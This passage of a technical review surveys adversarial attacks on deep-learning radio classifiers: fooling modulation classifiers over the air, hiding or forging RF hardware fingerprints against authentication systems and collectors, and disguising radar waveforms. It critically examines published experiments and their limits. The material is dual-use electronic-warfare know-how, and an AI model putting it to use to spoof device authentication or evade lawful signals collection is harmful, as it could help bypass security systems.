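In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) simulated a second transmitter whose perturbation passes through its own fading channel. They attacked a network of the same basic design as the one Flowers and colleagues used, on RML2016.10A at an SNR of 10 dB. The perturbation's channel combines loss over distance, random shadowing by obstacles and Rayleigh fading. A perturbation designed without accounting for this channel had almost no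 effect at low power.

An attacker that knows the channel can compensate for it. Dividing each perturbation value by the channel's gain at that sample makes the intended pattern arrive intact, but this method performed poorly because it puts most of the power where the channel is weakest. If the gains at two samples are 1 and 0.1, and the gradient is equally strong at both, the second sample receives 99% of the power.

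A better method is to multiply by the gain's complex conjugate, which has the same size and the opposite phase:

$$\delta[k] = p\,\frac{g^*[k]\,\nabla L[k]}{\lVert g^*\,\nabla L\rVert_2}$$

Here $\nabla L[k]$ is the gradient at sample $k$, written as a complex number, and $g[k]$ is the gain there. The channel to the collector multiplies the perturbation, which already includes the factor $g^*[k]$, by $g[k]$. The product $g[k]\,g^*[k]$ is the squared magnitude of the gain and has no phase, so the perturbation arrives in the right direction, with most of its power where the channel is strong. In the two-sample example, this method raises the loss five times as much as dividing by the gain does at the same transmitted power. An untargeted version of the method beat the others at most power levels.

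This attack requires knowing the network's parameters, the samples arriving at the receiver and the channel, and keeping the perturbation synchronised with the signal. Kim and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions. They designed one universal perturbation from 40 example signals, using exact knowledge of the channel. It did better than a perturbation designed for the exact signal by an attacker that knew only the channel's statistical distribution, so knowing the channel helped more than knowing the signal.

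Measuring the channel is a serious problem for an attacker targeting signals intelligence. A radio usually measures a channel with help from the other end, which either transmits a known signal or reports what it received, but a passive collector does neither. An attacker that knows the collector's position could estimate the channel's average loss, but not its phase.

An attacker who knows only the channel's distribution can draw many possible channels from it, compute a perturbation for each, and transmit the direction those perturbations have most in common. If every phase is equally likely, a fixed pattern has no effect on average under the linear formula. Any success must then come from the network's nonlinear response or from a simulated channel whose phases are less random than real ones.

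*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) extended these tests to attacks that use a surrogate network. A surrogate with the same structure as the target, but trained on different data, produced perturbations about as effective as those of an attacker that knew the target network but only the channel's distribution. When the surrogate had one extra layer of 256 units, the attack at high power was only about as effective as one that ignored the channel.

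In another test with two receivers on separate channels, a perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on the other. A collector with several receivers could exploit this. A perturbation designed jointly for both receivers fooled both, but the attacker needed to know both channels.

### Adding antennas

Using more transmitters doesn't necessarily make up for a poor channel. *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) reports that several independent attackers with one antenna each did no better than a single attacker with the same total power. This fits the phase argument, since uncoordinated perturbations don't reliably add up.

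Two antennas on one transmitter helped only if the attacker divided the power well. Giving more power to the weaker channel worked worse than using a single antenna, and favouring the stronger channel worked about as well as a single antenna. Sending all the power through whichever antenna would work best for the whole recording helped slightly. Switching, sample by sample, to the antenna with the strongest channel at that moment was clearly the best method. More antennas improved it further, especially at low power.

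Switching antennas helps only if the best antenna changes within 128 samples. At a million samples a second, a car moving at 30 metres a second covers less than 4 millimetres in that time, about 1% of the wavelength at 1 GHz, so the channel would hardly change and the attacker would keep using the same antenna. For the paging signal, 128 samples last 10 milliseconds and the car moves a whole wavelength, so switching could help. The result is more convincing for slow signals than for fast ones.

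### One waveform for many recordings

Restuccia and colleagues set up the problem more generally, for any network, channel and waveform. Their attacker doesn't adapt to each recording. It repeats a short waveform $\phi$, chosen to work over $S$ consecutive recordings:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f_c(z_s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{BER}(z_s)\le \mathrm{BER}_{\max},\;\; \lVert\phi\rVert_2^2\le E_{\max}$$

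$z_s$ is the received mixture of signal and attack, and $f_c$ is the network's confidence in the correct class. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker instead maximises the confidence in that label minus that in the correct one. The gradient passes through both the attacker's channel and the network, so the optimisation needs values for both. The method doesn't assume that the attack waveform lines up precisely with the emitter's signal.

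The test used a network with seven convolutional layers and the RadioML 2018.01A dataset, which has 24 modulations and 1,024 samples per recording. Without an attack, the network's accuracy was 60%. The attack reduced it to about 20% when there was no fading, still well above the 4% expected from random guessing. With simulated Rayleigh fading and a strong signal from the attacker, the attack kept most of its effect, reducing accuracy to about 30%.

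The attacker could make signals pass for many modulations that carry data in phase or amplitude, but rarely for AM, FM or GMSK, a smoothed form of frequency-shift keying. This supports earlier evidence that moving a signal between modulation families is hard. Restuccia and colleagues worked with fixed recordings, so they couldn't measure bit errors or test the limit on them. The 30% figure therefore doesn't show whether an intended receiver could still have decoded the emitter's signal.

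### Perturbations that arrive late or only sometimes

A cover transmitter that doesn't know the signal in advance has to listen, compute a perturbation and then transmit it. Zhang and colleagues model this case with separate channels from the emitter to the attacker, from the emitter to the classifier, and from the attacker to the classifier. The attacker therefore computes from a copy of the signal that differs from the classifier's. At a million samples a second, a 128-sample recording lasts 0.128 milliseconds, so even a fast computer may finish after the recording has ended.

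One study reports that low-power perturbations still reduced accuracy significantly when they were misaligned, when the channel degraded them, and when the attacker transmitted only intermittently. It distinguishes delays of whole recordings, which put the perturbation on a later part of the signal, from delays of a fraction of a recording, which make the perturbation straddle two recordings. The attacks tested were FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The targets were the RML2016.10A network and four protocol classifiers, three of them recurrent, with 512 samples per recording.

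Intermittent transmission saves energy but uses it less efficiently. If the attacker puts all its energy into half of the samples, their amplitude rises by a factor of 1.41, but the attacker can use only half of the gradient. If the gradient is spread evenly across the samples, the linear effect falls to 71% of that of continuous transmission with the same energy.

Zhang and colleagues also say that universal perturbations are no longer robust to time shifts of a fraction of a recording. This seems to conflict with Sadeghi and Larsson's result, perhaps because Sadeghi and Larsson used circular shifts, which only represent a pattern that repeats without gaps. A transmitter that sends the pattern once, or leaves gaps, wouldn't get the same protection against time shifts.

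### From simulation to real radios

All of these results on modulation classifiers come from simulated channels. The simulations also tend to isolate one problem at a time. Flowers and colleagues varied time and frequency offsets in separate tests, while Kim and colleagues simulated fading but assumed perfect synchronisation. A real transmission combines these problems with amplifier distortion and rounding in the receiver, and their combined effect could be larger or smaller than one would expect from the separate results. Both groups also attacked a small convolutional network, and a transformer might tolerate offsets differently.

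*Hacking the Waveform* (2020) went further by using real radios and a testbed with 64 antennas, but the network it attacked identified individual transmitters rather than modulations.

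## Can a transmitter hide or forge its hardware fingerprint?

Disguising the modulation doesn't remove the small hardware imperfections that identify an individual radio. Electronic-warfare systems began using these imperfections nearly thirty years ago, telling apart radars of the same type by unintended variations within their pulses. Reising, Tyler and colleagues note in *Improved RF Fingerprint-based Identity Verification* that most research has assumed a fingerprint is fixed and hard to copy. Software-defined radios (SDRs) weaken this assumption because they transmit whatever samples a computer gives them, including samples that imitate another radio's imperfections.

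In laboratory tests, attackers have hidden fingerprints fairly easily and forged them under favourable conditions. Most of these tests targeted authentication systems, which decide which devices to admit to a network, so not every result applies to a signals intelligence collector.

### Where a fingerprint comes from

Bluetooth Low Energy is a convenient example. It uses frequency-shift keying with a constant amplitude, so the ideal IQ samples lie on a circle. Each imperfection distorts the circle differently. Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Replicating the Signature*, model the samples as

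$$\begin{aligned}x[n] &= \big(x_I[n] + j\,x_Q[n]\big)\,e^{j(2\pi f_0 n T_s + \theta)}\\ x_I[n] &= (1-a)\cos(\phi[n]-\psi/2) + d_I\\ x_Q[n] &= (1+a)\sin(\phi[n]+\psi/2) + d_Q\end{aligned}$$

Here $\phi[n]$ is the phase that carries the bits, $T_s$ is the time between samples and $\theta$ is a constant phase offset. The I and Q parts pass through separate circuits whose gains never match exactly. A gain imbalance of $a = 0.02$ turns the circle into an ellipse, 2% too narrow along I and 2% too tall along Q. A phase imbalance $\psi$ between the two circuits tilts the ellipse. Some of the carrier also leaks through the mixer, the component that moves the signal to its radio frequency, and this shifts the centre by $d_I$ and $d_Q$.

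The frequency offset $f_0$ comes from the oscillator and makes the samples rotate steadily. The full model has eight parameters, including errors in the filter that smooths the bits and in the size of the frequency shift. It omits amplifier distortion, another common cause of fingerprints. An amplifier near its limit compresses the strongest parts of a signal. This has little effect on a signal with constant amplitude but would distort 16-QAM.

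Albousayri and Hamdaoui estimated the frequency offset and carrier leakage of 12 Bluetooth boards of the same model. Each board's estimates varied little across two receivers, three channels, and both cable and radio links. Most boards were easy to tell apart, but three had similar values.

A network learns fingerprints from labelled recordings of each device. Designers often use the preamble, the fixed pattern at the start of a packet, because it is the same for every device, so any differences come from the hardware, the channel and the receiver. If each device stayed in one place during training, the network could learn to recognise each device's channel instead of its hardware, so designers try to remove the channel's effects first.

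*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) shows how this works with LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio system for sensors. The paper's method corrects the frequency offset and turns each preamble into a spectrogram, a map of power over time and frequency, designed to be independent of the channel. Three networks trained on 36,000 packets from each of ten devices were all more than 92% accurate on recordings from different days.

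### Hiding is easier than impersonation

A transmitter hides its fingerprint if the classifier misidentifies it as any other device, and impersonates a device if the classifier misidentifies it as the one the attacker chose. Impersonation is usually harder, as are other attacks that require a specific wrong label.

The LoRa study measured both attacks with white-box PGD. At an SPR of 30 dB, the hiding attack reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%. An impersonation attack of the same strength made the network label only 21.3% of packets as the chosen device, and about a tenth of all packets probably came from that device anyway. The share labeled as that device rose to 71.6% at 25 dB and 98.9% at 5 dB, where the perturbation has nearly a third of the signal's power.

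The paper also reports 96.2% success at hiding with an SPR of 54 dB. This is hard to reconcile with about 95% at 30 dB, since the perturbation at 30 dB is 250 times as powerful and the paper reports that success increases with power.

The success rate of a universal perturbation levelled off at 90% because a strong enough pattern made every packet look as if it came from the same device. One packet in ten did come from that device, so those packets were still labelled correctly. An emitter using such a pattern would be hidden unless it was that device, but it couldn't easily choose which device it resembled.

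The universal perturbations transferred between networks, with success rates from 49% to 90%. The paper concludes that transfer works best between networks of the same type, which was true of the recurrent networks. But patterns designed on one convolutional network fooled the other only 52–57% of the time, while they fooled the recurrent networks 65–86% of the time. Matching the surrogate's type to the target's may therefore matter less than the paper suggests.

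In the most demanding test, the attacker knew neither the verifier's devices nor its neural network, and trained on ten other LoRa devices and a different type of neural network. It synchronised with each packet by listening to the first two of eight preamble symbols, then started its perturbation up to 1 millisecond later. Each symbol lasts about a millisecond at these settings, so the perturbation covered only five or six of the eight. It still caused 81.7% of packets to be misidentified at an SPR of 18 dB, while random noise of the same power caused almost no errors.

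In this experiment, however, the researchers added the perturbation to the spectrogram just before classification instead of transmitting it. This gives the attacker even more freedom than editing IQ samples, because an arbitrary change to a spectrogram may not correspond to any radio signal a transmitter could send. The 18 dB figure also compares powers within the spectrogram, so it doesn't show how much transmit power an emitter would need.

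### Disrupting a satellite's fingerprint

*SATversary* (Smailes, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on SatIQ, a system that authenticates messages from Iridium communications satellites. SatIQ converts the start of each message into a compact fingerprint and accepts the message if the fingerprint's distance from stored examples for the claimed transmitter is below a threshold. The dataset contains 1.7 million messages from 66 satellites, each with 48 transmitters.

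In one attack, a second transmitter sends a prepared jamming signal over the start of a genuine message. Smailes and colleagues designed this signal using the fingerprinting model's parameters and tested it offline on recorded messages. With the threshold set to accept 95% of genuine messages, a jamming signal 30 to 40 dB weaker than the message was enough to make the system reject half of them. Ordinary noise had to be much stronger, about 3 dB below the message, to have the same effect, so the designed signal needed 500 to 5,000 times less power.

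The attack worked about as well without phase synchronisation, probably because SatIQ's distance measure makes phase less important than it is in a cover attack on a modulation classifier. A genuine message starts close to its stored example, so a shift in almost any direction increases the distance between them.

An emitter could add a similar signal to its own transmission, and at a signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR) of 30 dB this would barely affect reception by its intended receiver. However, the emitter's operator would have to know the collector's fingerprinting model or find a surrogate that responds in much the same way.

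### A copied signal passes through more hardware

Replay is the simplest form of impersonation. The attacker records the target device and retransmits the recording. If $s$ is the ideal signal, $f_T$ the distortion from the target's hardware and $h_T$ the channel from the target to the attacker, a verifier that receives the replay records

$$r = h_A * f_A\big(q_A(h_T * f_T(s))\big) + n$$

The symbol $*$ stands for the combined effect of the channel's delays, echoes and fading. The attacker's receiver distorts the recording ($q_A$), the attacker's transmitter adds another fingerprint ($f_A$), and the replay travels to the verifier over a different channel ($h_A$). The genuine signal would arrive as $h * f_T(s) + n$, without the effects of the attacker's hardware or the first channel. The attacker's transmitter would distort even a perfect recording.

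Better equipment reduces these distortions. Smailes and colleagues cite an early experiment that reproduced fingerprints by replaying signals through an arbitrary waveform generator, an expensive laboratory instrument. A similar attempt with low-end SDRs had limited success.

In *Assessing Adversarial Replay and Deep Learning-Driven Attacks*, Tyler, Fadul and colleagues (2023) tested what an attacker could do with ordinary algorithms and two commercial software-defined radios (SDRs), which cost about $4,000 and $470. The targets were eight Wi-Fi adapters of the same model. The attacker either replayed a target's preambles or altered its own preambles with one of two neural networks. The first, an autoencoder, was trained to reproduce the target's preambles. The second, a generative adversarial network (GAN), trains a generator to imitate the target and a discriminator to spot the imitations.

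Random guessing among eight devices would be right 12.5% of the time, and the attacks often did no better. Their success rate peaked at 24% against ordinary preambles and at 33% against a system that first subtracted an ideal preamble and classified the remainder. Both maximums came from plain replay with the more expensive radio, so the neural networks didn't improve on the best replay results.

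The attacker did better in a live test in a simulated coffee shop. The network had three genuine users, and the verifier had also trained on the attacker's unmodified signals. Using the GAN and the more expensive radio, the attacker passed for two of the users 46.5% and 49.6% of the time. Its imitation of the third user was poor but still helped to hide it, as the verifier recognised the attacker 43.8% of the time, down from 97.65% without the imitation.

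Tyler and colleagues also tried to defend the verifier by adding a decoy class to its training data, recorded from another SDR of the same model as the attacker's. At an SNR of 30 dB, one classifier then rejected every imitation from the more expensive radio. Others still accepted 17–23% of some attacks, so the defence's effectiveness depended heavily on the classifier and the features it used.

The systems without a decoy class had to choose one of the eight known devices, however poor the match. Reising and colleagues instead compared each transmission only with the device it claimed to be, so their system could reject a poor match. They also used a matched filter, which correlates the recording with the expected preamble to raise the SNR. Their system accepted each genuine device at least 90% of the time. At an SNR of 9 dB, it stopped 45 of the 48 attacks, each at least 93% of the time.

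### Learning to cancel the attacker's hardware

An attacker can try to remove its transmitter's fingerprint by applying the opposite distortion to the signal before sending it. Smailes and colleagues trained a GAN to do this with replayed Iridium messages. The generator altered each message, an SDR transmitted it, and a second SDR received it through a cable or a device that emulates a radio channel. A discriminator then compared the result with genuine messages. Because each message passed through a real transmitter during training, the generator could learn to counteract that transmitter's distortion without access to SatIQ.

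They measured success by the equal error rate, which is the system's error rate when it is set so that the share of false messages it accepts equals the share of genuine messages it rejects. A perfect system has a rate of 0%, and guessing gives 50%.

| Channel | Plain replay (%) | Replay with GAN (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cable | 39.1 | 41.9 |
| Favourable, with a direct path | 26.4 | 39.8 |
| Poor, without a direct path | 26.4 | 26.5 |

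The GAN helped most on the favourable radio channel. On the cable, plain replay was already hard to distinguish from a genuine message, and on the poor channel, fading overwhelmed the corrections. A rate of 39.8% means that a verifier set to reject about 40% of genuine messages would still let through about 40% of the replays, so even this rate doesn't amount to reliable impersonation.

The generator worked almost as well with other SDRs of the same model, which suggests that it had learned to cancel distortions common to that model. The discriminator also benefited from those common features. Used as a detector, it had an equal error rate of 0.4% for replays, including those from SDRs absent from its training. On a separate collection of replays from a different type of SDR, its equal error rate was 15.9%, compared with 7.7% for the original SatIQ. Such a detector may therefore be worse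 than an ordinary fingerprinting system on unfamiliar hardware.

### Help from a second receiver

*Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who impersonates a target transmitter with help from a colluding receiver. The colluder receives signals from both the target and the attacker, and runs the same feature extraction and classifier as the verifier. It reports how the two signals differ, and the attacker adjusts a generative network until they match.

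Their main simulation reached success rates above 95%, but its ten legitimate devices and one attacker differed from one another only in the gain and phase imbalance between I and Q. Real radios have other imperfections, which the attacker would also need to imitate or cancel. The colluder also makes this a white-box attack, although Xu and colleagues suggest that a surrogate classifier could replace the colluder.

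The method relies on a feature intended to look the same at both receivers. It takes the logarithm of the signal's power at each frequency and subtracts the average. If $F(\omega)$ is the spectrum leaving the transmitter and $H(\omega)$ is the channel's response, this gives

$$2\big(\log|F(\omega)| - \overline{\log|F|}\big) + 2\big(\log|H(\omega)| - \overline{\log|H|}\big)$$

The first part describes the transmitter. The second part disappears only if the channel passes every frequency equally well. Echoes strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, so the colluder and verifier may still record different features.

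This probably explains why the attack failed in some channels without a direct path. Its success rate fell to 0.2% in one simulated indoor channel and 12.4% in a vehicle channel, but stayed at 97.4% in another indoor channel with milder echoes. With a strong direct path, the rate was close to 100% in all three.

Albousayri and Hamdaoui later tested the generative method on real Bluetooth recordings. The method worked very well when the attacker had both the verifier's receiver and its classifier, but its success dropped sharply when the attacker had only the receiver or neither.

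### Copying the imperfections rather than the recording

In Albousayri and Hamdaoui's impersonation attack, the attacker estimates the eight parameters of the target's fingerprint and uses them to generate a new signal instead of replaying a recording. The attacker can therefore choose the message as well as the fingerprint.

A small neural network makes the estimate. Nobody has to measure the true imperfections for its training, because the network learns by reconstructing recorded signals:

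$$\min_{\Phi}\; \big\lVert M\big(D(x),\,E_\Phi(\angle x)\big) - x \big\rVert$$

The demodulator $D$ recovers the bits from recording $x$. The network $E_\Phi$, with parameters $\Phi$, estimates the eight imperfections from the signal's phase $\angle x$. The modulator $M$ then rebuilds the signal from the bits and the estimates. Training reduces the difference between the rebuilt signal and the recording. A second training term, omitted here, compares their phases directly. Since $M$ is a fixed formula, the network can improve the reconstruction only by estimating the imperfections better.

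An optional second stage trains a surrogate classifier and uses PGD to refine the signal, which already carries the copied fingerprint. The attacker may change each value by at most 0.05, so the correction is small.

The attacker recorded the targets with its own receiver and had no access to the verifier's receiver or classifier. When Albousayri and Hamdaoui fed the forged signals directly into the verifier's classifier, it identified more than 97% as the device being imitated, out of a set of 12. With all 31 devices, the success rate fell to between 40% and 50%, depending on whether the attacker used the second stage, compared with the 3% expected from guessing. In a larger set, more fingerprints resemble each other, which makes it harder both to imitate a particular device and to recognise a genuine one.

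The copied fingerprint also worked on parts of a packet that the attacker hadn't used to estimate it. In one test, the attacker used the first half of a 220-sample recording and the classifier used only the second half. The attack's success fell by about 8.5 to 13.7% on average. A verifier therefore gains only modest protection by hiding which part of the packet it examines.

Albousayri and Hamdaoui then transmitted the forged signals over a cable, across 1.5 metres of open air, around a metal reflector, and across 7 metres in a room with many echoes. The SNR dropped from about 38 dB on the cable to 9–13 dB at 7 metres, and success decreased with it. The attacker's hardware and the rest of the path added a frequency offset of about 870 Hz, or 0.36 parts per million. Correcting this offset and the smaller carrier-leakage errors raised success by up to 20%, close to the direct-injection results.

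The correction may depend on information that a real attacker wouldn't have. A frequency offset measured at the verifier includes the error in the verifier's own oscillator, so an attacker without access to that receiver couldn't measure it directly. The attacker and verifier also used the same model of SDR, which may have made their recordings more similar than those from unrelated equipment. The uncorrected results are therefore a safer guide to what an outsider could achieve.

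The attack was least successful when the classifier used changes in phase from one sample to the next instead of raw IQ samples. These features also gave the highest accuracy for genuine devices when the channel or location changed. Correcting the frequency offset before classification, as the LoRa study did, would also remove one of the most distinctive imperfections that the attacker copies.

### Can anyone still read the message?

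Albousayri and Hamdaoui criticise earlier work for reporting success rates without checking the bit error rate. In their own test, ordinary PGD with full access and permission to change each value by up to 0.25 impersonated the target about 63% of the time, but the bit error rate rose to 14.63%.

The criticism is valid for the LoRa study, which measured misidentification but not communication performance. It doesn't apply to all earlier work. Albousayri and Hamdaoui themselves cite a 2026 simulation that balances fingerprint evasion against bit error rate, and Hameed and colleagues had already accounted for bit errors in their attacks on modulation classifiers.

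Leaving out the bit error rate (BER) matters more for some attacks than for others. If an emitter could hide its fingerprint with a perturbation 30 dB below its signal, few receivers would make more errors. Impersonation tends to require a stronger perturbation, so a missing BER could conceal an unusable link. With plain replay, the message may decode perfectly, but it is the target's old message rather than the one the attacker wants to send.

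The 14.63% figure also depends on the receiver. The Bluetooth demodulator in this test simply read bits from the change in phase between successive samples, so better filtering or coding might rescue some messages that the test counts as damaged. With signals scaled to unit power, a change of up to 0.25 in each I and Q value gives an SPR of at least 9 dB. Hameed and colleagues simulated an error-corrected link using GFSK, the kind of modulation Bluetooth uses, and it had no errors under a stronger perturbation than this.

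The parameter-copying attack avoids most of this problem because real radios already communicate despite imperfections of this size. The paper says that its small PGD correction doesn't increase the bit error rate, but for the over-the-air tests it reports only success in fooling the classifier. It therefore doesn't fully settle whether the attack leaves the bit error rate unchanged over the air.

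### From authentication to a passive collector

A verifier has a list of devices to admit, and each transmission usually identifies its sender as one of them. A passive collector has no such list and cannot rely on the identity given in a transmission, so it has to build its own library of fingerprints and determine whether each new signal matches an entry or comes from an unknown transmitter.

| Study | Attacker's knowledge | How the altered signal reached the classifier | What applies to a passive collector |
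|---|---|---|---|
| Tyler and colleagues | Recordings of the target | Radio transmission | Imperfect imitation can weaken recognition of the attacker |
| Reising and colleagues | Recordings of the target | Radio transmission | Allowing "no match" helps, but the collector has no claimed identity to check |
| *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* | From full knowledge to other devices and another network | Added to the spectrogram | Fingerprint classifiers share weaknesses; the power needed is unknown |
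| Smailes and colleagues | Full model for jamming; no model for the GAN | Offline for jamming; cable or channel emulator for replay | An emitter can partly cancel its own fingerprint without feedback from the collector |
| Xu and colleagues | Verifier's features and classifier | Simulation | Little, unless the attacker obtains a close copy of the collector's system |
| Albousayri and Hamdaoui | Recordings of known devices | Direct input and radio transmission | Forgery without feedback is possible, at least over short distances |

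Hiding a fingerprint carries over from authentication to signals intelligence more readily than impersonation does, but its effects differ. In authentication, hiding gains the attacker nothing, because a verifier rejects any device it can't match. An intelligence collector might instead record the signal as a new transmitter, breaking the link to earlier intercepts. That may be all the operator wants, but an unfamiliar radio could also attract attention. If the fingerprint changes with every transmission, the collector might count one radio many times.

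Reising and colleagues' one-to-one check would be difficult to use in this setting. Their system rejected other genuine devices at least 97% of the time. But if a collector ran a similar check for each of 100 devices in its library, and each check wrongly accepted 3% of unrelated signals, an unknown transmitter would match three entries on average. Stricter checks would miss more transmissions from devices the collector already knows.

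An emitter's operator that owns several radios may have an advantage over the attackers in these studies, because it can record one radio over a cable and make another imitate it without separating the fingerprint from an unknown channel. An operator could also generate a fingerprint that belongs to no real device, since the modulator accepts any plausible values for the eight imperfections. Both possibilities are inferences from the Bluetooth method, which Albousayri and Hamdaoui tested only for impersonating enrolled devices.

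Other information the collector has can expose even a good forgery. If two receivers locate the supposed device in different cities at the same time, at least one identification is wrong. The forger therefore also has to consider where the genuine radio is and when it transmits. None of the attacks tested here had to pass a check against this kind of information.

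## Can a radar disguise its waveform and still work as a radar?

A radar's signal is usually intended only for its own receiver, which listens for echoes of a pulse the radar has just sent and has an exact copy of. Changing the waveform is therefore much less of a problem for a radar than for a communications emitter. But a collector also identifies radars by the timing, frequency and length of their pulses, which a small perturbation within the pulse barely changes.

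### What the collector measures

The collector's receiver describes each pulse with a short list of numbers called a pulse descriptor word. *The Turing Synthetic Radar Dataset* (Gunn, Hosford and colleagues, 2026) uses five: time of arrival, centre frequency, pulse width, angle of arrival and amplitude. The angle and amplitude depend mostly on where the radar is and where its antenna points, so they help to tell radars apart but are of little use for identifying their type.

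A radar's pulse interval is the time from one pulse to the next. *Towards Radar Emitter Recognition in Changing Environments with Domain Generalization* (2023) describes it as a principal parameter for recognising radars. The pattern of intervals also often indicates what the radar is doing. For example, a radar might send a pulse every 1,000 microseconds while searching and switch to a shorter interval while tracking.

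The descriptor word doesn't record the modulation within the pulse, so the collector has to work it out from the IQ samples. Some radars use linear frequency modulation (LFM), also called a chirp, in which the frequency rises or falls steadily during the pulse. Others switch the phase in a fixed sequence, such as a Barker code, or jump between frequencies in a fixed order, as in a Costas code.

### Sorting the pulses

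A receiver in range of several radars records their pulses mixed together. Before the collector can classify any of the radars, it has to sort the pulses by radar, a step called deinterleaving.

The classical method is to look for time differences that keep recurring. Suppose one radar sends a pulse every 1,000 microseconds, starting at 0, and another every 700 microseconds, starting at 100. The first seven pulses arrive at 0, 100, 800, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 and 2,200 microseconds. No two neighbouring pulses are 1,000 microseconds apart, so the software also compares pulses that aren't neighbours. In a long recording, differences of 700 and 1,000 microseconds, and their multiples, occur far more often than any others and form peaks in a histogram. The software picks a likely peak, extracts the pulses with that spacing, and repeats the search on the rest.

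*Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* (Agnihotri and Kaur, 2026) explains why looking for a peak in the time differences between pulses often fails. Some radars add random jitter to the interval, which spreads the peak out. Others use stagger, cycling through several intervals, so one radar produces several peaks. Missed pulses leave double gaps, and false detections add meaningless differences.

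Their own method trains a transformer to give pulses from the same radar similar internal representations. A clustering algorithm then groups the pulses, without needing the number of radars in advance. They tested it on the dataset from Gunn and colleagues, which has 6,000 simulated pulse trains with an average of 30 to 40 radars each. Each block of 256 pulses came from about nine radars. The best version had an F1 score of 0.58, where 1 is perfect sorting. F1 falls when a group includes stray pulses or is missing pulses that belong in it.

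In a separate comparison, the network's F1 score fell from 0.87 to 0.37 when it received only each pulse's place in the list instead of its actual arrival time. The dataset leaves out echoes from the surroundings, so real recordings could be harder to sort.

After sorting, the collector can classify each radar by its sequence of pulse intervals, frequencies and widths, and by the modulation within its pulses. A multifunction radar changes several of these when it switches tasks, so the collector may also try to recognise its current mode.

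A radar might therefore do better to disrupt the pulse sorting than to target the classifier directly. If irregular timing made the software divide one radar's pulses among three groups, the classifier would receive three incomplete pulse trains. This is an inference from how the methods fail on ordinary jitter and stagger, since Agnihotri and Kaur didn't test a radar that chose its timing to defeat their network.

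### What the radar has to keep

A radar measures distance from the delay of an echo. With a plain 20-microsecond pulse, echoes from two objects less than 3 kilometres apart overlap. If the pulse is a chirp that sweeps over 10 MHz, the radar can separate objects about 15 metres apart, because resolution depends on bandwidth:

$$\Delta R = \frac{c}{2B}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light and $B$ is the bandwidth. To get this resolution from a long pulse, the radar uses a matched filter, which compares the received samples $r$ with a copy of the transmitted pulse $s$ at every possible delay $n$:

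$$y[n] = \sum_k r[k]\, s^*[k-n]$$

At the echo's true delay, all the products add up to a tall peak. At other delays they mostly cancel, leaving smaller peaks called sidelobes. The sidelobes from a large ship's echo can hide the echo of a small boat nearby.

Every measurement that the collector uses is also something the radar needs:

| Measurement | What the radar gives up by changing it |
|---|---|
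| Carrier frequency | Little, within the band that its transmitter and antenna cover |
| Pulse width | Energy: halving the width at the same peak power costs 3 dB |
| Pulse interval | Unambiguous range: an echo arrives before the next pulse from up to 150 km at 1,000 microseconds, but only 105 km at 700 |
| Modulation within the pulse | Resolution or low sidelobes, depending on the change |

The transmitter also limits how a radar can disguise its waveform, because radar amplifiers often run at full output, where they are most efficient but can't reproduce changes in amplitude. Huang and colleagues list a low peak-to-average power ratio among the advantages of linear frequency modulation, whose amplitude is constant throughout the pulse. Adding a perturbation to such a pulse changes both the amplitude and the phase of its complex samples, but the amplifier removes the amplitude changes and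 transmits only the phase changes. A perturbation in random directions loses about half its energy this way, so designers should work with changes of phase and timing from the start.

### The cost of a 10% perturbation

Suppose a radar keeps its total energy the same but puts 10% of it into a perturbation $p$ that is orthogonal to the original pulse $s$, which means that their products add up to zero over the pulse. If $s$ and $p$ each have an energy of 1, the new pulse is

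$$\tilde{s} = \sqrt{0.9}\, s + \sqrt{0.1}\, p$$

A filter matched to $s$ ignores $p$ at the true delay, so the peak has 90% of its former power. The loss is

$$-10 \log_{10}(0.9) \approx 0.46 \text{ dB}$$

Echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, so the radar's range shrinks only from 100 kilometres to 97.4. If half the energy went into the perturbation, the range would still be 84 kilometres.

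The radar can make this change without varying its amplitude, for example by shifting the phase by +18.4 degrees in half of the samples and by −18.4 degrees in the other half. The square of the sine of 18.4 degrees is about 0.1, so about a tenth of the energy moves into the orthogonal part.

The perturbation does more harm at other delays, where it no longer cancels. The 20-microsecond chirp has about 200 independent values (its length times its bandwidth), so a random perturbation with 10% of the energy would add sidelobes about 33 dB below the peak on average. An ordinary chirp already has sidelobes 13 dB below its peak, close to it in range, but the added sidelobes would matter in a radar that suppresses the ordinary ones to detect weak targets.

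The radar could avoid the 0.46 dB loss by matching its filter to $\tilde{s}$ instead, but the sidelobes would then depend on the whole new waveform and may be better or worse than before. The survey *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) describes a similar practice in defences against false echoes, where the radar makes secret changes to its pulses and adjusts its receiver to match. Radars often find moving targets by subtracting successive echoes so that stationary objects cancel. If the perturbation changes from pulse to pulse, the sidelobes change too, and stationary objects cancel less well.

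A communications receiver that doesn't account for the perturbation performs much worse, as in the earlier example of a 20 dB link that dropped to about 11 dB. It has to identify each symbol separately, so it can't average out a disturbance within one symbol over the rest of the signal. The radar has the whole pulse as a reference and only needs to measure the echo's delay and strength, so it can add up hundreds of samples and cancel the perturbation.

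The collector also has a range advantage, because the pulse reaches it directly while the radar has to detect an echo that has travelled both ways. The collector can therefore often record the pulse cleanly at distances where the radar receives no usable echo from the collector.

### Published attacks

Little research has been published on radars that attack a collector's classifier, and much of the recent work covers related problems. An early example is *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples* by Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023), who simulated Barker, Costas and LFM signals at SNRs from −10 to 10 dB and trained networks to recognise them from spectrogram images.

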